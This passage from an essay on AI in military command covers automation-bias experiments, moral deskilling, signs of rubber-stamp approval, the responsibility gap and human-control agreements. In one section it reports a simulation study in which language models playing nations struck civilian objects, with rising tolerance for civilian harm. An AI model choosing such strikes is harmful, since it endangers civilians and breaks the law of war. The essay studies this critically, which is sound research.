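Controlled experiments can separate people's errors from the machine's. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports one of the largest, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

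People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. A little familiarity with AI therefore seems to make people more likely to follow its advice than having none. Harder rounds raised the rate by about three percentage points, which suggests that difficulty and haste have a modest effect. Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

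In May 2025, researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the civilians. These percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

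Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, which would make rejection a much bigger problem than too much trust in the AI. This figure is probably too high. According to the paper, the analysis covers only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four out of nine rounds, would produce about 524 trials with any advice at all, and the results table has 516. So the table seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who kept a correct answer in one of those trials would count as having rejected the advice.

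The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is generally sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A headquarters that labels a tool "validated" can expect officers to accept more of its output, even if the label doesn't reflect the tool's accuracy.

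Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' better performance, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were student volunteers with no responsibility for a unit. More importantly, everyone in the experiment had to give an answer before seeing any advice. An Army staff that starts from a machine's draft skips that step, so the experiment may understate how easily an AI tool could mislead the staff. The experiment also did not test whether people notice something the tool has left out, as the strategists did with Taiwan.

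"Black Box Warfare", an Israeli study that Schneier (2026) drew attention to in *AI for Military Support*, came closer to real military work. Its researchers rebuilt a military targeting aid and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it deserves trust. The aversion was strongest when a strike risked a lot of collateral damage.

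This is good evidence that soldiers do not simply follow a targeting aid's recommendations, at least when civilian lives are plainly at stake. It applies less well to planning. A targeting aid presents a recommendation that somebody has to accept or reject, whereas a drafting tool makes hundreds of small choices about verbs, timings and priorities, few of which seem to call for an objection.

People have died from both kinds of error. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defence missiles killed three people. Failures in the system's automated tracking and identification contributed, as did an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

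Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. The cadets' rate was far lower, so a headquarters should not assume the higher figure applies to its own officers. The aid's accuracy may matter more than any average acceptance rate. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

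There is less research on senior officers. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. Their trust depended on technical, operational and oversight conditions. But an officer may describe sensible conditions for trust in a survey and forget them when tired. None of these experiments had a commander approve an operation order.

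### Commanders who consult a chatbot themselves

The commander who is supposed to check the output of the staff's AI tools may also be using one. In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, then acting commander of the Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters, "Chat and I are really close lately." DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads* reported that his command regularly used AI to predict supply needs, and that he hoped it would do more for intelligence. He was also trying to build models to help individuals make decisions, including personal decisions that affected his organisation and its readiness.

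*Army Leaders Embrace AI for Command Decisions* (2025) described General Taylor's use of AI as a way to improve command decisions. The Eighth Army then gave a narrower account, reported in The Blaze's *US Army says it is not replacing 'human decision-making' with AI*. Eighth Army spokesman Jungwon Choi said that Taylor did not use AI tools to make personnel, operational or command decisions, and that he had been referring to their use "in a learning and exploratory capacity".

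The two accounts are compatible, because a general can ask a chatbot about a decision without letting it decide. But the clarification, which covers only making decisions, does not settle how much a chatbot's answer may influence a commander who then decides, and that influence could turn approval into a formality.

The more serious problem is that the commander and the staff may make the same mistakes, which would make the commander's own mission analysis a much weaker check on the staff's. Suppose the staff misses one serious error in five, and so does the commander. If their misses are unrelated, only one error in 25 gets past both of them. If both rely on a model with the same blind spot, as many as one in five could get through, the same rate as if the commander had done no analysis. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call the wider danger "algorithmic monoculture", in which shared systems leave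 fewer people able to notice what the systems miss.

Using different models might help. In the staff college's mission analysis trial, published in Small Wars Journal, one company's model wrote the instructions and, to avoid bias, another company's model carried them out. Nobody tested whether this reduced bias, and models trained on similar text may still share many errors.

A commander who has already formed a view can still usefully ask a chatbot for objections to it. The executive officer at Fort Polk did something close to this, but he took the tool's questions into a meeting where everyone could hear them. Staff officers cannot challenge advice they have never seen. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) cites Taylor's remarks and argues that AI is no replacement for a staff. It adds that a commander who uses AI overwhelmingly for personnel matters gives subordinates the impression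 that they are not a priority. A commander could avoid much of this by telling the staff what he or she asked the chatbot and how it answered.

### Losing the ability to object

Officers can object to a bad plan only if they know enough to see what is wrong with it. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the Army's staff school, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that AI may gradually take this ability away. They start from Aristotle's idea that people acquire practical wisdom by exercising it, as they become brave by doing brave things. Deferring to a machine is also a habit, so an officer who does it every day may become worse at judging, even if the machine's decisions are better than the officer's. They call this "moral deskilling".

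Ringquist and Thompson's argument is philosophical, and they offer no measurements. They also decline to say whether Israeli leaders who used AI in Gaza lost any skill. But the argument fits the U.S. Army's view of how judgment develops. According to ADP 6-0, commanders acquire judgment from experience, training and study, and experience helps them dismiss impractical courses of action quickly. It is unclear how a lieutenant who never has to calculate when a column will arrive would gain that experience. Any loss of judgment would also appear late, since a captain who plans with AI today may not command a brigade for another fifteen years.

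Losing a skill matters only if people still need it when the machine is wrong or unavailable. Armies often give up skills, such as using a slide rule, that few officers miss. Officers could also use the time an AI tool saves to practise judgment, as the captains say their brigade did.

Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, proposes that the Army decide which skills those are. Her "competence line" would sort work into tasks for machines, tasks for people and machines together, and skills that soldiers must keep without assistance. Commanders would train and assess soldiers accordingly. The failed link-up suggests one skill for the last group: anyone who approves a product should be able to make a rough version of it by hand. The commander need not be able to produce a full movement table, but should know that 12 kilometres of forest track takes about four hours at night.

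### Remedies and the evidence for them

Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think about a problem before asking an AI tool about it. Their own game partly tested this. The organisers kept the team away from Donovan at the start, but the players still anchored on its plan once they got access. A delay is probably not enough unless planners use it to commit to an answer. The cadets committed to an answer first and rarely switched to a wrong one after seeing the advice. But the experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show that committing made the difference. Committing first takes little time, so it is worth doing anyway. A commander could write half a page on the problem, the aim and the likely main effort before anyone opens the tool.

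The captains recommend controls in their Modern War Institute article, including a single authoritative copy of each product, version control, and a named validator for each class of product. They write that a brigade that adopts AI without these controls is worse off than one that does not adopt it. That may be true, but they did not compare brigades of the two kinds.

Version control stops two battalions from working from different drafts, but it would not have saved the link-up, because everyone had the same wrong hour. A named validator could have saved it, but only with the right instructions. An officer told to recalculate every movement time from the map would have found the error, while one told to "review the timeline" might have signed it because it looked tidy. Kahn and colleagues cite research that gives some indirect support for recalculating, since it found that the most effective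 designs against automation bias make people verify the output independently.

Written limits on what AI may do are useful under pressure, and the captains sensibly advise putting them in standing procedures. But a rule about who makes a decision does not control how carefully that person considers it. A commander could follow the rule and still approve each reserved decision in ten seconds. None of the sources reports a test of such rules.

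Rehearsing without the tools, which the captains recommend in case the network fails, would also show whether officers still have the skills to question a machine's draft. Wilcox and Metcalf go further and tell users to stop using the tool whenever it begins to erode their understanding of the plan. Again, nobody has published a comparison. The staff college could run one without much difficulty by having one group practise by hand once a month and another not at all, then asking both to find errors in the same draft order.

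They also propose breaking the models in training so that planners see them fail, but this could lead planners to trust the models too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people distrust a system more after it fails, even if it is normally reliable. Kahn and colleagues conclude that automation bias and algorithm aversion may need separate remedies, because reducing one does not automatically reduce the other.

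Making the software explain its recommendations is the only remedy here that researchers have tested on soldiers in a controlled experiment. In the Israeli study that Schneier highlighted, explanations reduced algorithm aversion. That helps when officers reject good advice, but a commander who approves too readily has the opposite problem. According to Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. A fluent explanation of the 0300 link-up might have made the order easier to sign.

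### How an inspector could tell

An inspector visiting a headquarters will find signatures on all the orders whether the approval was real or nominal. Other evidence is more useful.

| What to examine | Suggests real approval | Suggests nominal approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The commander's guidance | It predates the first machine draft | It appears after the draft, or repeats its phrases |
| The commander's answers, without notes | Names a rejected option and the assumption most likely to sink the plan | Repeats the summary |
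| The validators' records | State which source each person checked and what was wrong | Contain only names and times |
| Changes before approval | Some affect tasks, timings or priorities | Affect only wording |
| An error planted during training | Somebody finds it and corrects every document it reached | It reaches the battalions |
| Planning with the tools switched off | Slower, but the staff produces a workable order | The staff does not know where to start |

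No single sign is enough to show that approval has become a formality. A commander may change nothing in a draft because the staff wrote down what he or she had already decided. In the U.S. Army's account of the Ruhr campaign, Collins visited his units, gave instructions in person and reviewed the day with his staff. His operations officer then put out a memorandum confirming what Collins had said. The corps issued only 20 field orders in the whole European campaign, about two a month. An inspector who counted Collins's corrections might have found hardly any, though Collins was clearly making the decisions. Better evidence is that he gave his instructions before the staff wrote them down.

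Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose "narrative audits", which record a commander's reasoning so that others can examine it. These would help an inspector, provided the commander supplied the reasoning. A language model can write a convincing explanation of a decision that nobody thought about, so the inspector should also ask the commander for the reasons in conversation.

Planted errors are the most revealing test, especially when the tools are accurate enough that careless approval rarely causes a visible failure. Even a few are informative, since a validator who catches half of such errors on average has only about a 3 per cent chance of finding all five in a set of five. At least one should be a plausible but wrong timing, and another should be an omission, because people can miss an omission without misreading anything. The inspectors need a reliable way to withdraw the errors afterwards,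 and they should never plant them in an order for a real operation.

Setting a target for how often commanders reject or change a draft order would be a mistake. Once commanders learn that an unchanged order looks suspicious, they can make a trivial change to every one.

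## Should the limits hold as AI improves?

Many of the reasons for caution so far have been mistakes by AI models, such as a wrong march time, a reversed phase line or a plan that ignored its resource limits. Better models will make fewer of these mistakes, so the case for keeping decisions with the commander would weaken if it depended on them.

People who defend the limits often mix arguments about capability and responsibility. The capability argument is that machines cannot make these decisions well. The responsibility argument is that somebody has to answer for the result, so machines must not make the decisions however well they perform. The three captains from the 101st Airborne rely on responsibility, although the errors they list are evidence about capability. A headquarters that writes rules about AI needs to know which argument each rule is based on, because it should review capability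 rules whenever it gets a new tool but keep responsibility rules even if the tool is perfect.

### Novelty, calculation and the enemy

Wilcox and Metcalf make the broadest version of the capability argument. They say command requires abductive reasoning, by which they mean drawing inferences about problems without precedent. They expect generative AI to fail when war produces something new, because it predicts from what came before. They cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions from Korea to Ukraine. By their account, he found no meaningful pattern in those decisions, which would leave a machine that works by finding patterns with nothing to learn from.

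Their main example does not support this very well. In the strategists' exercise, the model failed to mention Taiwan, but so did the students. The facilitator noticed the gap by comparing these students with earlier classes, which is the kind of reasoning from past observations that Wilcox and Metcalf allow machines.

Some of their claims are also out of date. They write that AI "does not create or produce knowledge" and only rearranges existing ideas, but models now prove mathematical results that nobody had proved before. Their criticisms of AI's arithmetic, geospatial reasoning and memory came from experiments with 2025 models and may no longer apply. But success in mathematics is weaker evidence of ability in war, because anyone can check a proof before relying on it, while a plan isn't really tested until the enemy responds.

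Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, argues that war is hard to reduce to calculation. He retells an old and probably invented story about Pentagon officials who in 1967 fed a computer every number they had on ships, tanks and ammunition, and asked when they would win in Vietnam. It printed, "You won in 1965." In reality, the Pentagon measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the count to please their superiors, and even an accurate count would not have measured the Viet Cong's determination. According to a history Gallitelli cites, only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure.

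He draws three objections from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. Numbers don't measure courage or the will to fight. Each side reacts to the other, so nobody can predict the effects of an action with certainty. Information in war is also often wrong.

The objection about courage has weakened most, because it applies mainly to formulas. A language model can read a battalion commander's description of exhausted soldiers as easily as a table of tank strengths, though it may not give the description the right weight. The other two objections concern the battlefield, so a better model does not remove them. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, illustrates this with weather forecasting, which would be much harder if the storm were trying to destroy the forecasting system's sensors.

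Missing data and an enemy who reacts are problems for officers too. Gallitelli's examples of unpredictable events include Germany's mobile offensives from 1939 and Ukraine's resistance in February 2022, and the forecasters who missed them were human. These objections are good reasons to distrust any forecast, but they do not show that officers forecast better than machines.

An adapting enemy is in one respect a worse problem for software than for a human officer. An enemy who obtains a copy of a headquarters' model can run it thousands of times to find a feint that fools it, but can't do the same with an officer. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, suggests a more useful test than the model's reliability alone. It argues that when AI generates plans or predicts an enemy's behaviour, the critical question is whether people and machines together can adapt as the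 situation changes. Answering that question requires testing the headquarters rather than the model.

### Language models in simulated wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested which targets GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 chose when they played nations in 90 simulated crises across three regions of the world. All three attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 of these strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The models' tolerance for civilian harm also rose as a crisis went on, from an average of 16.5 on Drinkall's measure in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

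These were general-purpose models that nobody had adapted for military work, and they are now well out of date, so the figures are weak evidence of how a late-2026 model would behave. The study also compared the models with one another, not with officers playing the same crises.

The differences between the models are more lasting evidence, because later models may behave far better and still differ from one another. LLaMA-3.1 ordered nearly four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini-2.5 in the same scenarios. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model is a choice about how much legal and moral risk to accept. In most headquarters, a procurement office would make that choice, possibly on price, long before any commander saw a plan.

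### Prediction and judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay offer a more durable way to divide the work. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that machine learning makes good data and clear human judgment more valuable by making prediction easier. They had set out this reasoning earlier in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020).

A decision can be split into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a battalion will reach a bridge before the enemy does. Judgment means deciding what each outcome is worth. An organisation that can make more predictions needs more judgments about what to do with them. An article in War on the Rocks likewise proposes breaking decisions into parts and asking which suit an algorithm and which need a person.

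Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work best when data are plentiful and the aim is clear, as in much of logistics. Strategy and command usually have neither, so people should keep the advantage there. Automation becomes dangerous when the aim is clear but the data are poor, because the software still pursues its goal and may hit the wrong target. They say planning has plenty of data but requires difficult judgments, and they recommend that people and machines do it together. The brigade at Fort Polk divided its work roughly this way.

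They accept that software can apply a human judgment by itself if someone can specify it precisely in advance. In medicine, some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, so a program could recommend it. But treatment for diabetes or depression varies so much between patients that a doctor has to judge each case. A brigade commander's decisions about the reserve mostly need the same case-by-case judgment.

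The economics explains why judgment becomes more valuable, but not why it has to be human. According to an account of the work from Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, "judgment is where humans must intervene". The claim that humans must do it needs a separate argument, because the rising value of judgment also gives people a reason to develop substitutes for human judgment.

Software could try to learn a commander's judgment from past choices. In the earlier bridge example, a commander who chose the road implied that the bridge was worth more than 40 casualties. Suppose the same commander, facing a similar objective, refuses a plan that would add 12 casualties to raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points. That implies a value below 60 (12 divided by 0.20). For the same gain, accepting 4 extra casualties requires a value above 20 and accepting 14 requires a value above 70, so software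 could infer from only two choices that this commander would probably accept 4 and refuse 14.

This could work well for routine daily decisions, but it is much less reliable for the ones the captains reserve. A choice reflects what the commander believed as well as what the commander valued. An officer who took the road because a scout said the enemy artillery had left would look, in the data, like an officer who did not mind losing soldiers. The value a commander places on a bridge also applies only to that bridge on that day. And commanders make few such choices in war. They make many in training, but no lives are at stake there, so they may choose more boldly.

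More data would reduce some of these problems, and nobody can rule out that software will eventually predict a commander's choices very accurately. M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory in Canberra, leaves that possibility open in Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). He defines strategy as calculating the relationship between ends and means, which he says does not presume a human strategist.

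Even if software correctly predicts that a colonel would accept 12 casualties for the bridge, the colonel has not yet accepted them. Whether that matters depends on the responsibility argument.

### Who would answer for the decision

A commander is accountable to superiors for the mission, to soldiers for the risks to their lives, and to the law for whom the unit attacks. Software cannot be accountable to any of them, as the fuel example showed, even if its predictions improve.

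Philosophers call the resulting problem a responsibility gap. Drinkall traces the term to a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias and describes the worry that human-machine teams make it unclear who was responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known military version of the argument in a 2007 work on autonomous weapons. If such a weapon commits an atrocity, he argued, its programmers can say that they could not foresee what it would choose, the commander can say that he did not make the choice, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Because a just war requires someone we can fairly hold responsible for the killing, Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

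The usual reply is that the officer who deploys the system remains answerable for it, which fits the Army rule that commanders answer for everything their units do. This closes the gap if "responsible" means that a named person faces the consequences. But Sparrow's point was about fairness, and an officer might reasonably object to a court martial for a choice nobody could have predicted. The objection is weaker if the officer could have kept the decision but chose to delegate it to the system.

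The reply also weakens the captains' case. If an officer can answer for a decision that software made, then responsibility requires only that some human be accountable, and software could keep making the decisions. This seems right for much staff work. A supply officer who lets a well-tested program allocate fuel can answer for having trusted it, and doesn't owe anyone a fuller explanation of why a particular truck was sent north.

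Answering for something can also mean giving reasons, which a commander who merely relied on the software may be unable to do. Suppose a company loses thirty soldiers on the road, and the survivors ask the commander why they did not use the ford. "The software rated the road higher" explains why the commander trusted the software, but not why the bridge was worth thirty soldiers. To explain that, the commander must have decided before the attack that it was, or at least understood and adopted the grounds for thinking so. So when people are owed a reason for the sacrifice itself, responsibility justifies having a human make the decision as well as answer for it. This clearly applies to setting the intent and accepting a serious risk. It also applies to choosing between two plans when they differ in what they would sacrifice, but hardly at all when one is simply more likely to work with the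 same losses.

Keeping a decision human may lead to more deaths, though. If 80 percent of attacks chosen by software succeeded, compared with 70 percent of those chosen by officers, leaving the choice to officers would mean ten more failed attacks in every hundred. The families of soldiers killed in those attacks might well have preferred the software's choice, even if an officer could better explain his own. This is the most serious difficulty for the responsibility argument, and it grows as the models improve.

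Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction between prediction and judgment resolves much of this problem. If the software does better because it predicts better, the commander can use its predictions and still decide what the bridge is worth, so the army gives up little of the advantage. It would give up more if commanders kept overruling accurate estimates out of pride, or if software became better than they are at deciding what is worth dying for. It is hard to say what evidence could show that software decides this better, since the people affected would disagree about what counts as better.

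Even reliably good advice leads over time to the moral deskilling that Ringquist and Thompson describe. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) introduces an essay by Thomas A. Smith, a law professor. Smith argues that institutions add to the problem when they demand a justification only from people who depart from the machine's recommendation. An army could at least correct that imbalance by asking officers for their reasons whether they accept or reject the machine's plan.

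### What the proposals would hand over

Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argue that the traditional division of a headquarters into sections is too slow. They propose three designs for smaller staffs that work through AI agents, which they say could shorten decisions from days to minutes. The Cove's article describes a hypothetical AI partner, Niner+, for the commander of a battlegroup of 600 to 1,200 soldiers. The most radical proposal comes from Lacey (2026) in *Humanity's Last Order*, an essay about war after 2030.

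| Proposal | What AI would do | What people would keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networked Staff (Jensen and Strohmeyer) | An agent for each staff section drafts its part, such as likely enemy plans or attack guidance | Staff officers review each agent's work, and the commander decides |
| Relational Staff (Jensen and Strohmeyer) | Rival groups of agents each run a whole planning cycle within seconds | The commander gives each group its task and chooses between the results |
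| Adaptive Staff (Jensen and Strohmeyer) | A planning agent drafts options, and operations agents keep revising them | A small staff directs the planning agent, and the commander decides |
| Niner+ (The Cove) | Checks the commander's draft intent, war-games the options, and advises on risk before and during the fight | The commander makes the final decision throughout |
| War after 2030 (Lacey) | Controls operations entirely, at least in the decisive early engagements | The commander's intent, set beforehand |

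Only Lacey would formally take any of the captains' five functions away from people. Even so, the Relational Staff changes the commander's position a great deal. A commander might tell one group of agents to plan an area defence and another to plan a spoiling attack, which hits the enemy while it is still preparing its own. That leaves the most important choice to a human. But no officer in the room would have built either plan, and rival groups that run on the same model may share its blind spots.

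Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge that this design is fragile because it depends on a commander with enough experience to ask the right questions. They want officers to study historical campaigns, but commanders have traditionally gained much of the experience they need in the staff jobs the design would remove.

The report favors the Adaptive Staff, but its evidence is thin. The researchers held three workshops with experienced officers, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to evaluate the designs against three Chinese operations: a blockade, a missile and air campaign, and a landing. The Adaptive Staff was the models' consensus choice. Language models' opinions on how a headquarters should use them are a reasonable source of ideas, but no substitute for having officers fight using each design. Jensen and Strohmeyer themselves call for a long campaign of such experiments.

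The Cove article discusses what could go wrong more openly than most advocates do. Niner+ would train beside the commander for years and learn his or her habits, including signs of fatigue and a tendency to outrun supplies. It could also war-game each option tens of thousands of times. If its advice conflicted with that of the intelligence officer, a young captain the commander had met a few weeks earlier, the commander would probably follow Niner+. After enough such disagreements, the captain might stop offering a view. The article considers this outcome likely, perhaps inevitable, even though nobody intends it.

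If the commander is killed, the next officer in line takes command and inherits an agent that reflects years of the dead commander's judgment. The article suggests that if the new commander defers to the agent by instinct, the agent is effectively in command. The Army rule that command passes to a soldier would still hold, but it would not determine whose judgment the battlegroup followed. A headquarters could reduce this danger by limiting the inherited agent to facts and calculations until the new commander has set a new intent.

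### If the enemy decides faster

Lacey predicts that any military that insists on keeping a person "in the loop" or "on the loop" will lose because it will be too slow. A person is "in the loop" when software needs their approval for each action, and "on the loop" when software acts unless they intervene. His forecast depends on artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people do. He expects it by 2035 at the latest. As evidence that AI is already speeding up warfare, he writes that the Maven system made targeting five times faster and that adding Anthropic's Claude brought a further tenfold increase.

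Those figures are for targeting, where the action that follows may take minutes, but seizing a bridge takes longer. Suppose a brigade spends 23 hours planning an attack and its infantry then needs four hours to march. If AI did all the staff work in 10 minutes and the commander took 30 minutes to choose, the brigade would be in place after 4 hours and 40 minutes instead of 27 hours. Letting AI make the choice as well would save at most another 30 minutes, so the brigade would get about 98 per cent of the possible time saving with the commander still deciding.

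The calculation changes when the action is quick. If drones could take the bridge in 20 minutes, the whole cycle would last an hour with the commander and half an hour without, and an enemy who removed its own commanders could act twice for each of the brigade's actions. Against incoming missiles, even 30 seconds is too long, which is why navies already let software shoot them down. So the speed argument should change the limits for only some actions, depending on how long the action takes and how bad a mistake would be. In claiming that the argument applies to everything, Lacey assumes that the decisive engagements will all be fast. That is possible, but he does not show it.

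Acting faster does not guarantee winning either. Lacey cites the pace of the American strikes on Iran as a sign of what AI makes possible, but Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that strategic air power failed again in the same war, even with AI's help. Goldfarb and Lindsay had predicted more generally that if AI becomes good at solving one military problem, a clever enemy will try to change the problem, for instance by attacking an alliance's cohesion or prolonging the war.

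The speed argument also depends on what the other side does. If both sides would rather keep people in charge but each fears that the other will not, both may give up control anyway. An agreement could prevent that if each side believed the other was keeping to it.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

Presidents Trump and Xi have discussed the subject at least twice. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) covers their September summit. The White House said afterwards that they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

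The American account of the November talks comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes. In the same sentence he said the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he later spoke only of launching a "major military operation". The first version would cover even a battalion's patrol, but because Bessent did not define "major", the later ones might not cover a brigade's attack.

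China's official account is broader and commits China to less. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's proposal rather than an agreement, and it does not mention military decisions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes another difference between the two leaders from the same day.

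Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Compliance would be hard to check, because a foreign government cannot see whether a general considered an order for an hour or clicked "approve" at once. Both governments could also comply with Bessent's version while software chose every brigade's course of action, as long as a person had launched the operation.

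Armed forces are adopting AI tools quickly. M.L.R. Smith reports in Military Strategy Magazine that NATO declared its Maven system fully operational in August 2026, after about 550 people had used it at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre. Smith also reports that the US Defense Department's priorities for faster adoption include operational planning and command and control.
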